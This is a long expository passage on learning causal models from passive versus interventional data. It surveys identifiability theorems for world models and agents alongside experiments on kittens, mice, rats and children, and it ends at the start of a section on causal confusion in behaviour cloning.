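*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) gives this approach a general foundation for exchangeable data, in which the order of the cases carries no information. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden parameter were drawn first and each case were then drawn independently using that parameter. Guo and colleagues consider pairs (X, Y), such as the symptom and diagnosis of each patient in a hospital. They add the condition that, once the earlier symptoms are known, the earlier diagnoses carry no further information about the next patient's symptom. They prove that the data then behave as if there were two independent hidden parameters, one for how common the symptom is and one for how doctors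 diagnose it.

This makes the direction of the arrow testable with only two patients per hospital, provided there are many hospitals. If symptoms cause diagnoses, the first patient's symptom doesn't help predict the second patient's diagnosis once you know the second patient's symptom. If the arrow pointed the other way, a different independence would hold. In simulations with two samples per environment, the test's accuracy approached 100% as the number of environments grew towards 4,000. Simulations of graphs with four variables used 100,000 environments. The method assumes no hidden confounders, and it offers no advantage if the hospitals are all alike. Pooling every hospital's records into one table also destroys the information, because the test depends on knowing which patients came from the same hospital.

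### Time order

Timestamps can rule out a later event as the cause of an earlier one, but they can't rule out a hidden common cause of both. Falling air pressure, for example, brings storms and also lowers barometer readings before the storms arrive. Under the criterion known as Granger causality, one series counts as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Barometer readings improve storm forecasts in this way, so they would count as a cause of storms unless the records also included air pressure. Timestamps can also mislead about direction. Brain scanners that measure blood oxygen detect neural activity after a delay that varies, so a scan may register an effect before its cause.

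### When the variables themselves are hidden

All of these methods start from a table whose columns are meaningful variables. A camera supplies pixels, and no single pixel represents the position of a block or the angle of a joint. Causal representation learning tries to recover such underlying, or latent, variables and the relations between them from raw data. This is impossible without further assumptions, because many different sets of latent variables can generate the same images.

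Even a successful method can't recover everything. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) describes a robot facing a red block and a blue block. One model might store the red block first and another the blue block first, but both make the same predictions and choose the same actions, so there is no point in requiring the data to single out one of them. The paper therefore calls a world model identifiable up to equivalence if any two candidates that fit the data differ only in ways that don't affect the intended use. Which differences are harmless depends on the part of the model. Swapping the blocks' storage places is harmless if the model relabels its actions to match. For causal graphs, the usual standard is Markov equivalence, but two Markov-equivalent graphs can imply different effects for the same action, so meeting that standard is not enough for planning.

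In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), proved a result of this kind for a method that some video models resemble. LeJEPA trains a network, the encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers. It pulls the lists for related images, such as nearby video frames, close together, and it keeps the overall distribution of the lists Gaussian so that the network can't give every image the same list. The theorem assumes that

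- the latent variables are independent of each other, and each one's next value depends only on its own current value;
- their statistics don't change over time;
- each next value is a fixed fraction ρ of the current one plus independent noise, with the same ρ for every variable;
- the latent variables are Gaussian.

Under these assumptions, any encoder that minimises the training objective recovers the true latent variables up to a rotation or reflection, because distorting them makes the future less predictable. If a latent variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, a linear function of it keeps that correlation, while a purely quadratic one has 0.9² = 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73, so an encoder that distorts the latent variables nonlinearly scores worse than one that only rotates them. Klindt and colleagues also proved that if the other general conditions hold (independence, stationarity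 and additive noise), linear recovery is guaranteed only for Gaussian latent variables.

Klindt and colleagues tested the method on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew pairs of poses at random to fit the assumptions, a linear function relating the encoder's output to the joint angles explained up to 95% of the variance. They also took pairs from recordings of a trained program moving the arm towards targets, and there the angles never explained more than 50% of the variance in the encoder's output. Much of the information about the angles was still present, because a linear readout explained about 80% of the variance in each joint's angle at the best spacing between frames. They conclude that data for such models should come from movement close to a random walk.

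The experiment doesn't show that goal-directed behaviour itself is the problem. The random condition used unconnected pairs of poses, not a moving arm, and the recordings broke several assumptions: the angles weren't Gaussian, one joint moved faster than the other, and the shoulder could turn full circle. The researchers also scored both encoders on images of randomly drawn poses, which resembled only the random condition's training data. Still, *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) reports a similar failure in a robotics model. When the model was trained only to predict what comes next, its internal state carried almost no readable information about which way the robot's gripper was turned (a correlation of at most 0.11). Adding the robot's measured physical state to the training raised the correlation to 0.98.

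LeJEPA also recovers less than a causal model. The theorem's first assumption rules out any influence of one latent variable on another, so there is no causal structure between them to find. A rotation also mixes the variables. If the encoder outputs the sum and the difference of two joint angles, changing one output while holding the other fixed moves both joints. This mixing is harmless for a planner that only measures its distance from a goal, but *DSReg* (2026) points out that a controller meant to move one object needs that object's variables kept separate.

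Recovering the state also doesn't show what actions do to it. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to recorded actions and found that learning their effects separately requires the recorded actions to vary in any given state. Suppose a driver always corrects 40% of the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and the car ends each second at half its previous distance. Without steering, the car might have stayed at 90% of that distance, in which case the steering removed 40 percentage points. Or the car might drift back to half the distance by itself, and the steering does nothing. The recordings fit both explanations. A little random variation in the steering makes its effect identifiable in principle, but errors in the learned effect remain hard to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, if the random part of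 the actions has a standard deviation of 0.1, a model's prediction error on the recorded behaviour can be 100 times smaller than its error on more varied actions.

Varied actions can also undo the mixing. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) proved in *I Act Therefore I Am* that a method related to LeJEPA can recover each latent variable separately, up to their order and a one-to-one rescaling of each, if different actions change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. Their condition requires 2d + 1 suitable actions for d latent variables, or five for a two-jointed arm. The theorem treats actions as inputs from outside the system and doesn't require the learner to have chosen them. Recordings of someone else's movements could therefore be enough if the movements are varied, which rules out recordings of an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation.

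## Whether competent agents must have a causal model

One can also ask what an agent must know to perform well, rather than what a learner could infer from data. People often read the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. A controller that does the same thing in every state also fits that description. They prove that an agent able to keep performing well when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment.

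### Adapting to a changed environment

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret, as before, is how much utility it loses on average compared with the best possible policy. The task is *unmediated*, meaning that the decision doesn't affect any of the environmental variables that determine the utility. Diagnosis is unmediated, unlike steering a robot, because naming a disease doesn't change which disease the patient has. The best decision must also depend on how likely the environment's states are, since otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about them.

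The environment changes through *local interventions*, which alter a variable according to a rule that ignores all the other variables. Examples are fixing the variable at one value and adding 2 to the value it would have had. These interventions make sense for any causal graph, whereas making X depend on Y would create a loop if Y already depended on X. A mixture of interventions picks one at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies but can't practise in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment, and who must make good decisions from the first day.

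They prove three theorems:

- If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities that go with it, for all variables that affect its utility, including those that do so only by informing its decision.
- If its regret never exceeds some small δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.
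- Conversely, a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to work out an optimal policy for any utility function over the same variables, under any of these interventions. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to its errors.

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average, so no decision depends on it.

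An agent's decisions can reveal causes, as in the example of the two coins that match on 80% of tosses. Suppose an agent bets on coin Y without seeing either coin and wins 1 if it is right. With probability q, somebody sets X to heads, and otherwise they set Y to tails. The agent knows q but not which coin was set. If X causes Y, a bet on heads wins with probability 0.8q, so heads is the better bet once q exceeds 0.625. If X has no effect on Y, heads wins with probability 0.5q, which is never more than half, so the agent never has a reason to switch to heads. An observer who gradually raises q and sees the agent switch from tails to heads at 0.625 can calculate that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

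The general proof repeats this trick with other interventions. It begins with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes, some of which the agent may never observe. If a hidden coin affects both X and Y, the agent must also bet correctly when somebody sets the coin.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the permitted regret was 30% of the pre-intervention difference in expected utility between the two decisions.

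The argument may look circular, since an agent that decides well under every intervention must already know a lot about interventions. Richens and Everitt accept that such decisions belong to the level of doing. They are surprised by how much one can infer from a single variable, the agent's decision, including how hidden variables affect each other. But the theorems assume the hard part, which is that the agent meets a very demanding standard of performance. They show what that standard amounts to in causal terms, but not how an agent could come to meet it.

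### Reaching many goals

Most agents do affect their environment, so Richens and colleagues consider an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state the environment is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The environment's rules stay fixed while the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

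Suppose pressing a button opens a gate 70% of the time. An agent is offered two goals: to have the gate open at most r times in 100 presses, or to have it open more than r times. Its first move commits it to one of them. An optimal agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 70. An observer who sees only these choices can work out the probability that the gate opens from the value of r at which the agent switches.

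An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little too early or too late. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound on the error is about 0.07 if the agent never does worse than the best possible policy (δ = 0), and 0.10 if its failure rate is 0.5. So even an agent that fails often must have quite an accurate model if it can handle long goals. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, the possible error is 0.014, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent's model may give the event zero probability.

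An agent with only immediate goals, by contrast, needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve its goal at the very next step. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer useful limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. The sizes of the probabilities matter when the agent has to compare sequences of steps.

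Pursuing many goals in one environment also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. Suppose the state has two parts, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. To plan, an agent needs to know only how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action, and those probabilities are usually consistent with either X affecting Y or Y affecting X. The direction matters when something other than the agent's usual actions changes X.

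### How much competence the theorems need

One objection to the theorems is that no real agent performs well on every goal or under every intervention. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof doesn't use every goal. To recover one transition probability, it needs only about n goals like the choice about the gate, where n is the depth. By the count in Nayebi (2026), *What Capable Agents Must Know*, a whole environment requires roughly n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50, that is about 100,000 goals, though all have the same simple form.

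They also tested agents that violate the assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, each agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the formula gave no useful bound. But the world models recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and they improved at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The agents had learned from recordings of random actions, so they were passive learners in the sense used here. Their data were interventional and covered the available actions well, which was enough for them to acquire a usable world model.

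Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average. If an agent's average regret over the test goals is low, the average error in the recovered probabilities is low too, even if the agent chooses its actions partly at random. But this weaker assumption gives a weaker bound. Longer goals shrink only one part of the error, and the rest is at least as large as the average regret, whereas in Richens and colleagues' bound, sufficiently long goals can make up for any failure rate below 1.

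Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the full state. It may then be impossible to recover the transition probabilities, but the agent must still remember whatever its goals require it to tell apart. For example, a robot that has turned into one of two identical-looking corridors must remember which way it turned if the corridors lead to different places. Other researchers also extended the original result in 2026, including Santiago Cifuentes, who dealt with partly hidden states too. None of these results covers the level of imagining. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what each action would do doesn't settle questions at that level, except where outcomes involve no chance.

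### What follows for passive training

A trained agent's policy depends on its data, the assumptions built into the training method, and chance. If a method guaranteed low regret under all local interventions, one could recover an approximate causal model from the policy it produced, so the data and the method's assumptions must together have identified that model. Therefore, if they do not identify the causal model, no training on those data alone can guarantee low regret under all local interventions.

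Richens and Everitt apply this to a classifier that predicts a label from features the label causes, as a disease causes symptoms. Without further assumptions, the training records fit either direction of causation, so a classifier guaranteed to be robust to changes in either variable would have to work out which one causes the other. Symptom records from the changed setting could help, even without diagnoses, because a change in how common a disease is affects how common its symptoms are only if the disease causes them.

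Passive training can still succeed. The data may include other people's interventions, the method's assumptions may be right, or the agent may be lucky. The agent may also face only a few kinds of change, in which case Richens and Everitt expect it to need only part of the causal model.

The theorems also don't show that a competent agent stores a causal model in any readable form. A huge table listing the best decision for every intervention would satisfy them, because one could calculate the model from it. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they proved the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

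### Predicting a future and comparing actions

Some robot controllers, known as world-action models, appear to plan by predicting what will happen next, for example as a video, and then inferring which action goes with that future. With unlimited data and perfect training, this gives a robot trained on demonstrations no advantage over behaviour cloning, which predicts the demonstrator's action directly (Yu, 2026, *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*).

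Take a demonstrator who sometimes pushes a door and sometimes pulls it:

| | Door opens | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator pushes | 30% | 30% |
| Demonstrator pulls | 40% | 0% |

A world-action model trained on these demonstrations predicts that the door will open 70% of the time. When it predicts an open door, it infers a push with probability 3/7 and a pull with probability 4/7. When it predicts a shut door, it always infers a push. Overall it pushes 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 = 60% of the time, exactly as often as the demonstrator, and so does a behaviour-cloned model. The same thing happens for any situation h, action a and future y:

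Σ_y P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h)

A controller that compares actions would instead calculate from the table that the door opens after 50% of pushes and 100% of pulls, so it would always pull. Both controllers can learn the same probabilities, but only the second uses them to predict what would happen after each action. The forecast that the door opens 70% of the time is wrong for both pushing and pulling.

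Comparing actions works only if the data covers the actions being compared and no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, if the demonstrator pulled only after seeing that the latch was off, the table would exaggerate the benefit of pulling.

Yu's equivalence holds for controllers that sample from the futures they predict. A controller that always aimed for an open door would pull 57% of the time, which is better than the demonstrator's 40% but worse than always pulling. Even where the equivalence holds, a world-action model can outperform behaviour cloning in a real test, because predicting videos may help a network learn useful features from limited data. But better performance isn't evidence that the model has learned the effects of its actions. Yu suggests testing that separately, by having a model predict the results of several specified actions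 from the same starting point.

Yu also proves a *separation theorem*, which shows how much one intervention can reduce regret. A demonstrator always takes an action that gives a reward of 0.5. The alternative always gives a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in another, and the demonstrations are identical in both. A learner that sees only the demonstrations must choose the alternative with the same probability p in both worlds. Its regret is (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.25. Either kind of imitator copies the demonstrator and has a worst-case regret of 0.5. A single trial of the alternative reveals which world the learner is in, and it can then choose with no regret.

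As with the two coins, more watching doesn't help. Yu doesn't count the loss from the trial itself, which would be 0.5 in the bad world. However, the proof doesn't require the learner to run the trial, so a passive learner with a record of someone else's trial would do just as well.

### When failures don't show what went wrong

Acting does not help if the agent never varies what it does. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that plans with a learned world model and gets a poor result. The cause may be the world model's predictions or how the agent chooses actions, and the record of what happened may not be enough to tell which.

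In a simplified version of their example, an agent can take one of three actions. Action A never earns a reward, B earns a reward of 1 with probability p, and C always earns 1. The agent's planner considers only A and B, and its world model wrongly predicts that no action earns anything. The planner breaks ties in favour of A, so the agent always takes A and loses 1 compared with taking C. With a correct world model, it would have taken B and earned p on average. The faulty world model accounts for p of the loss, and the planner's failure to consider C accounts for the remaining 1 − p.

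The agent's record looks the same whatever p is, so any method of estimating the world model's share of the loss from that record must be off by at least 0.5 on average for some value of p. This is true however many episodes are recorded, and even if we know exactly how the planner works. Checking the world model against the record doesn't help, because its predictions about A are correct and all its mistakes concern actions that the agent never takes.

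The theorem is about assigning blame for failures, and it doesn't rule out learning causal models from passive data in general. Trying B repeatedly would reveal p. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of simulated worlds. The two worlds in each pair had the same world model and the same record, but one untried action had a different result in each. They attributed the failure correctly 50.25% of the time from the record alone, which is about chance, and every time with targeted trials of the untried action.

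## Self-produced and passive movement in animals and people

In Yu's example, the learner can tell which world it is in from a single trial of the untested action, no matter who carries out the trial. Psychologists and philosophers have often cited an experiment on kittens, which Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963, as evidence that animals, by contrast, have to move themselves to learn how to use their sight.

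### Walking kittens and carried kittens

Held and Hein worked with ten pairs of kittens. They kept eight pairs in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, and let the other two pairs see light earlier, but only while held still. Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and walked around a post in the centre. The other sat in a gondola on the opposite side, and a mechanical linkage moved the gondola whenever the first kitten walked or turned, so both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way. Between sessions, all the kittens lived in the dark, where they could walk about.

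Every day, the experimenters lowered each kitten towards the edge of a surface. A normally reared kitten stretches out its front paws before it reaches the edge. In most pairs, the walking kitten began to do this within two weeks, but the carried kitten did not. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, give the length of exposure as eight weeks, but that was the age at which the youngest kittens started the exposure.

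The kittens were then tested on the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a board across the middle. A patterned surface lay just beneath the glass on one side of the board and far below it on the other. Every walking kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials, while the carried kittens did so only about half the time. The carried kittens weren't blind, since their pupils reacted to light and their eyes could follow a moving object. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the carried kittens that Held and Hein retested passed the test too.

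A later experiment by Hein and colleagues, which Bermejo and colleagues describe, suggests that being carried may do some harm. Kittens that were carried first and walked later needed more hours of walking to acquire the paw response than kittens that walked from the start. This may be because the carried kittens had learned that what they saw did not depend on what they did, and then had to unlearn it.

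### Efference copy

When an animal turns its head, the image of the room slides across its eyes. The same happens if the room turns around the animal. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain tells these cases apart by keeping a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, called an efference copy, and using it to predict how sensory input will change. The brain would then attribute changes that match the prediction to the animal's own movement, and anything left over to the outside world. Stimulation caused by the animal's own movement is called reafference.

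Held extended this scheme with a memory that stores each command with the sensations that came with it. When a familiar command starts to have a new result, the newer pairs gradually outweigh the older ones, and the animal's predictions adapt. According to Bermejo and colleagues, Held described this mechanism in only one paper and later wrote more simply of a correlation between movements and their sensory results.

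On this account, the carried kitten's experience contained no pairs of steps and resulting changes in view, because it had walked only in the dark and had seen the striped walls only while being carried. This is another case of the coverage problem, and more hours in the gondola would not have solved it.

Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had made the kittens too timid or inhibited to respond to what they saw. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten passed both the paw test and the visual cliff with the eye it had used while walking, but failed both with the eye it had used while riding. General timidity can't explain this, because the same animal took both sets of tests. But the kitten may have paid less attention while riding, which would also have affected only one eye.

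The learning was also specific to particular movements. Kittens that grew up unable to see their own paws could find their way around by sight, and they still stretched their paws out towards an approaching surface, but they couldn't aim them accurately. If a kitten had seen its paws with only one eye, it could aim them only when using that eye. Hein adds in *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* that guided reaching can't develop before guided walking. Hein suspected that eye movements come before both, as an inborn link between seeing and moving that the other skills depend on. If so, even a kitten in a gondola has some of what it needs, because it can still move its eyes.

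### Prisms and wheelchairs

Adults have long experience of moving and seeing, but researchers can disturb the relation between the two by placing a prism in front of the eyes, which shifts the whole view sideways. At first, people miss objects they reach for. With practice they usually correct the error, and when the prism comes off they miss in the opposite direction for a while. This aftereffect shows that they have recalibrated their movements rather than just deliberately aiming to one side.

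In one of Held's experiments, participants marked where they saw the corners of a square, before and after watching one of their hands through a prism. Some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves corrected their errors. In another experiment, people wore prisms while they either walked around or were pushed in a wheelchair, and again only those who walked adapted.

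Held's group then let participants propel the wheelchair themselves. They still didn't adapt, although walkers did, so controlling their own movement was not enough. The researchers concluded that the sensory feedback has to come from the kind of movement that needs recalibrating, in this case walking. Bermejo and colleagues expect that people would adapt in a self-propelled wheelchair if they had longer, and that experienced wheelchair users would adapt faster. On either account, these participants had to learn how a particular body or vehicle moves through space.

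Other laboratories had trouble repeating Held's results. Several found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. One explanation is that people who look at their hand through a prism can also feel where it is. The seen and felt positions differ by the same amount whoever moves the hand, and the brain may need only that difference to correct the error. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded that self-produced movement matters only because it makes certain information available. By the end of this debate, most researchers thought that self-produced movement helped people adapt but wasn't necessary.

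Some of the evidence still favours the active group. Held and colleagues had people explore a scene of random spots through prisms that made straight lines look curved or tilted. People who rode in a wheelchair or cart showed an aftereffect, but a much smaller one than people who walked. In more recent experiments by Mark Wexler, people perceived depth differently in the same ambiguous pattern of visual motion depending on whether they had moved their own heads or somebody else had moved them. Apparently, the feeling of being moved doesn't fully replace the motor command.

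### Passengers that passed

The kitten experiment was especially hard to repeat. Walk, Shepherd and Miller suspected that the carried kittens had been bored. They had some kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side, but kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with nothing to hold their attention could not.

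Kittens that drive a cart influence what they see, so they aren't passive in the sense used here. The kittens that watched toy cars are a better counterexample. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, describe these kittens' cart as stationary, so the kittens had no more experience of how walking changes the view than Held's passengers did. If the result is right, an animal can learn to avoid a drop without that experience. But as Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out, these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and the toy cars may have given them a reason to do so. No version of the experiment compares an animal that acts with one that doesn't act at all.

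Walking might also help in a way unrelated to its consequences. *Sensory experience during locomotion promotes recovery of function in adult visual cortex* cites the discovery that neurons in a mouse's visual cortex fire more than twice as much when the mouse is running as when it is still. The researchers kept one eye of each mouse closed for months, then reopened it and found that watching patterns while running helped the visual cortex recover. The walking kittens may therefore have had more responsive visual systems during their sessions, as well as more information.

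Another objection is that the cliff and paw tests measure what a kitten does, not what it sees. Froese and Ortiz-Garin explain that the carried kittens may have seen the drop but not known how to use what they saw to guide their legs. This is plausible under a well-known theory of vision, which holds that one brain pathway serves perception and another guides action, so early experience could affect the second more than the first. Freud, Behrmann and Snow (2020), in *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, show that the two pathways aren't so clearly divided. For example, monkeys became worse at perceiving three-dimensional shape when researchers temporarily inactivated part of the action pathway. A deficit in linking sight to movement might therefore affect seeing too, but the kitten tests can't show whether it did.

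Human infants provide some evidence that perception can develop considerably before walking. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) moved four-month-olds in a chair while they looked at a rod whose middle was hidden. The infants perceived the visible ends as one object when the rod itself moved, but not when its image shifted across the eye only because the chair moved. They could therefore distinguish the rod's motion from their own before they could crawl, although they could already move their heads and eyes.

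### Mice in virtual corridors

*Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) reports experiments by Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller on what the brain learns from an animal's own movement. They raised mice in the dark except for six two-hour sessions, starting when the mice were 32 days old. In each session, two mice ran on separate floating balls with their heads held still, each facing a screen that showed a striped corridor. One mouse's running moved the stripes on both screens. The other mouse was free to run, but its running didn't affect what it saw.

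The researchers then gave every mouse control over its own corridor and occasionally froze the stripes for a second while it ran. In the mice that had always had control, 38% of 2,259 recorded neurons responded to the freeze, compared with 20% of 2,104 in the other group. The first group's neurons showed no overall response when the mice stood still and watched a replay of the same freeze, so they were responding to a mismatch between the mouse's running and what it saw. In the second group, the average response was about as large during the replay as during running, so these neurons were responding mostly to what the mouse saw.

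Attinger explains the mismatch response as a subtraction. Running excites certain neurons and visual motion inhibits them, and in a mouse with normal experience the two roughly cancel out. When the stripes freeze, the inhibition stops and the neurons fire. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt had proposed something similar. Both groups of mice responded normally to the start of running and to the start of visual motion, so both signals were reaching the visual cortex. The uncoupled mice had not learned how the two signals were related, but they began to learn this once they had normal experience.

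The uncoupled mouse is only a partial analogue of the carried kitten, because the kitten sat still while the stripes moved, whereas the mouse ran and the stripes moved independently of its running. Froese and Ortiz-Garin object that such experiments remove both the animal's control and the regularity of its experience, so either loss could explain the deficit. A mouse that learned that its running didn't move the stripes would have been right about the only lit environment it had known.

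Attinger measured neurons but not behaviour. Widmer, O'Toole and Keller connected the two in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* (2022). They removed the NMDA receptor, which many forms of learning depend on, from the visual cortex of mice, either before the animals' first visual experience or in adulthood. All the mice later had a week to learn to steer down a virtual corridor to a drop of water. The six mice that lost the receptor before their first visual experience didn't improve. The 13 that lost it as adults did, and so did six ordinary mice reared in the dark. The first group also failed to learn to correct their course when the corridor suddenly swung by 30 degrees. Learning in the visual cortex during first visual experience evidently matters for later skills. But the first group also responded less to ordinary visual patterns, so the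 lack of a link between running and seeing may not be the only reason they failed.

### Separating control from information

An ideal test would give an active and a passive learner the same movements and sensations, so that only control differed. Froese and Ortiz-Garin came close with 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each person held a device whose vibration strength depended on the distance to the nearest object, and both devices in a pair were fixed to the same sliding bar. One person slid the bar back and forth past two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, while the other let their hand move with it. Each then said which object was wider. There was no evidence that controlling the bar made people more accurate.

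Unlike the carried kittens, the passive partners could feel their own hand moving and match the movement to the vibrations. With that information, having control gave no measurable further benefit. But this was one small study of a simple judgement, and some participants said they had relied on deliberate strategies instead of a sense of space.

Some theories hold that we understand other people's movements by rehearsing them in our own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that people born without arms, or with very short ones, could recognise, anticipate and remember arm movements as well as anyone else, though with some variation between individuals. They had learned how arms move by watching, but they had also spent their lives acting with the rest of their bodies. The finding therefore shows that people can predict a movement they have never made. It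 doesn't show that someone who had never acted at all could do the same.

It makes sense that personal experience should matter most for learning about one's own body. How far the view shifts when I take a step depends on the length of my legs, so I can't learn it exactly from anyone else's steps. Even my own earlier experience may not be enough. Bermejo and colleagues describe work by Karen Adolph, who found that infants who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling don't automatically avoid them once they start to walk. They have to learn again what their body can do. Personal experience should matter less for learning whether a drug cures a disease, because that doesn't depend on who gives it.

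The carried kitten's failure is also very weak evidence about models trained on logged actions, because the kitten had no record of the actions. A robot's log lists each motor command next to the camera image that followed, whereas the kitten saw only what followed another animal's steps, not the steps themselves. A model trained on video without a record of actions is in a similar position to the kitten.

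### From watching to causal knowledge

None of the movement experiments tested whether an animal that only watches can learn that one outside event causes another. Aaron Blaisdell, Kosuke Sawa, Kenneth Leising and Michael Waldmann tested this with rats in 2006. The rats first learned that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by food. If they took the light to cause both, the light would correspond to air pressure in the barometer example, and the tone to the barometer reading.

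Later the rats got access to a lever they had never used. Some rats heard a tone whenever they pressed it, while others heard the tone without having done anything. The second group searched for food more. This is the right response in both cases, because a tone that comes by itself suggests that the light has been on and food is due, whereas a tone that the rat has produced suggests neither. When the rats had learned instead that the tone came first and led to the light and then to food, it made little difference how the tone had come about. The rats seemed to have worked out the effect of an action from observation alone. (Language models sometimes get this wrong, and treat the results of their own actions as evidence, as a later section describes.)

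Dominic Dwyer, John Starns and Robert Honey disputed this in 2009. A rat pressing a lever has less opportunity to put its nose in the food tray, and they argued from their own experiments that this competition could explain the result without any causal reasoning. Blaisdell's group had evidence against this explanation, because competition alone should also have reduced searching in the rats that had learned the other sequence, and it did not. It remains unclear what the rats understood, but even if they reasoned causally, they were not purely passive learners. They had only observed the light, the tone and the food, but they had spent their lives learning that some events follow from their own actions.

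Very young children seem to need help to act on what they predict. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues reported in 2010 that two-year-olds who repeatedly saw one event followed by another learned to expect the second, but didn't try to bring it about by producing the first, although four-year-olds did. The two-year-olds succeeded if a person had set off the first event, if the objects touched each other, or if an adult described what happened in causal language.

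Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik found a similar preference for human action in 2012. In their experiments, children saw that using one of two identical objects set off an effect some distance away, while using the other did nothing. When given the chance, they chose the object that worked and looked towards the place where the effect would occur. If the effect had come before its supposed cause, they chose at chance. Children between two and three inferred the cause more readily when a person had produced the events than when the same events happened by themselves. These children learned a cause without having acted on it, from what amounts to interventional data. They also seem to have given those data more weight than mere sequences, which is sensible if people usually act for reasons unrelated to hidden causes of the effect.

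Adults can reason from observation to action if somebody tells them the causal graph. In a 2005 study by Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer, people learned which invented hormones affected which, then looked through records of them. Their predictions matched what the causal graphs imply. If one hormone raised two others, people who found one of the two high expected the other to be high too, but less so if an injection had raised the one they found high. If the hormones formed a chain, people's predictions differed little whether the first hormone had risen naturally or after an injection.

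Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2003) asked participants to infer a hidden causal graph. Participants saw which words a group of aliens were thinking of and had to work out which aliens could read which others' minds. From observation alone, they did better than chance, but not well. They did much better when they could put a word into one alien's head and see which others picked it up. Some of this difference was to be expected, because several of the possible graphs fit the same observations.

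Part of the benefit of intervening has little to do with the statistics of the resulting data. David Lagnado and Steven Sloman showed in 2004 that people who intervene use timing as a simple cue, inferring that whatever changes just after their action was probably caused by it. A learner with a good record of when each action occurred could use the same cue without acting.

In 2006, David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir compared people who had the same interventional data. Those who had chosen the interventions themselves learned the causal structure better than those who watched the results of someone else's choices, and better than those who had to carry out interventions someone else had selected. Since the data were the same and carrying out the interventions wasn't enough, the advantage must have come from deciding what to test. In another experiment, the order of the interventions made it easier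 to see why someone had chosen them, and the watchers' disadvantage was smaller.

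## Causal confusion when a model copies an expert

Behaviour cloning trains a network on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's actions from observations, such as camera images. This procedure does not distinguish the features the expert was reacting to from those that merely accompanied the reaction.

### The brake light

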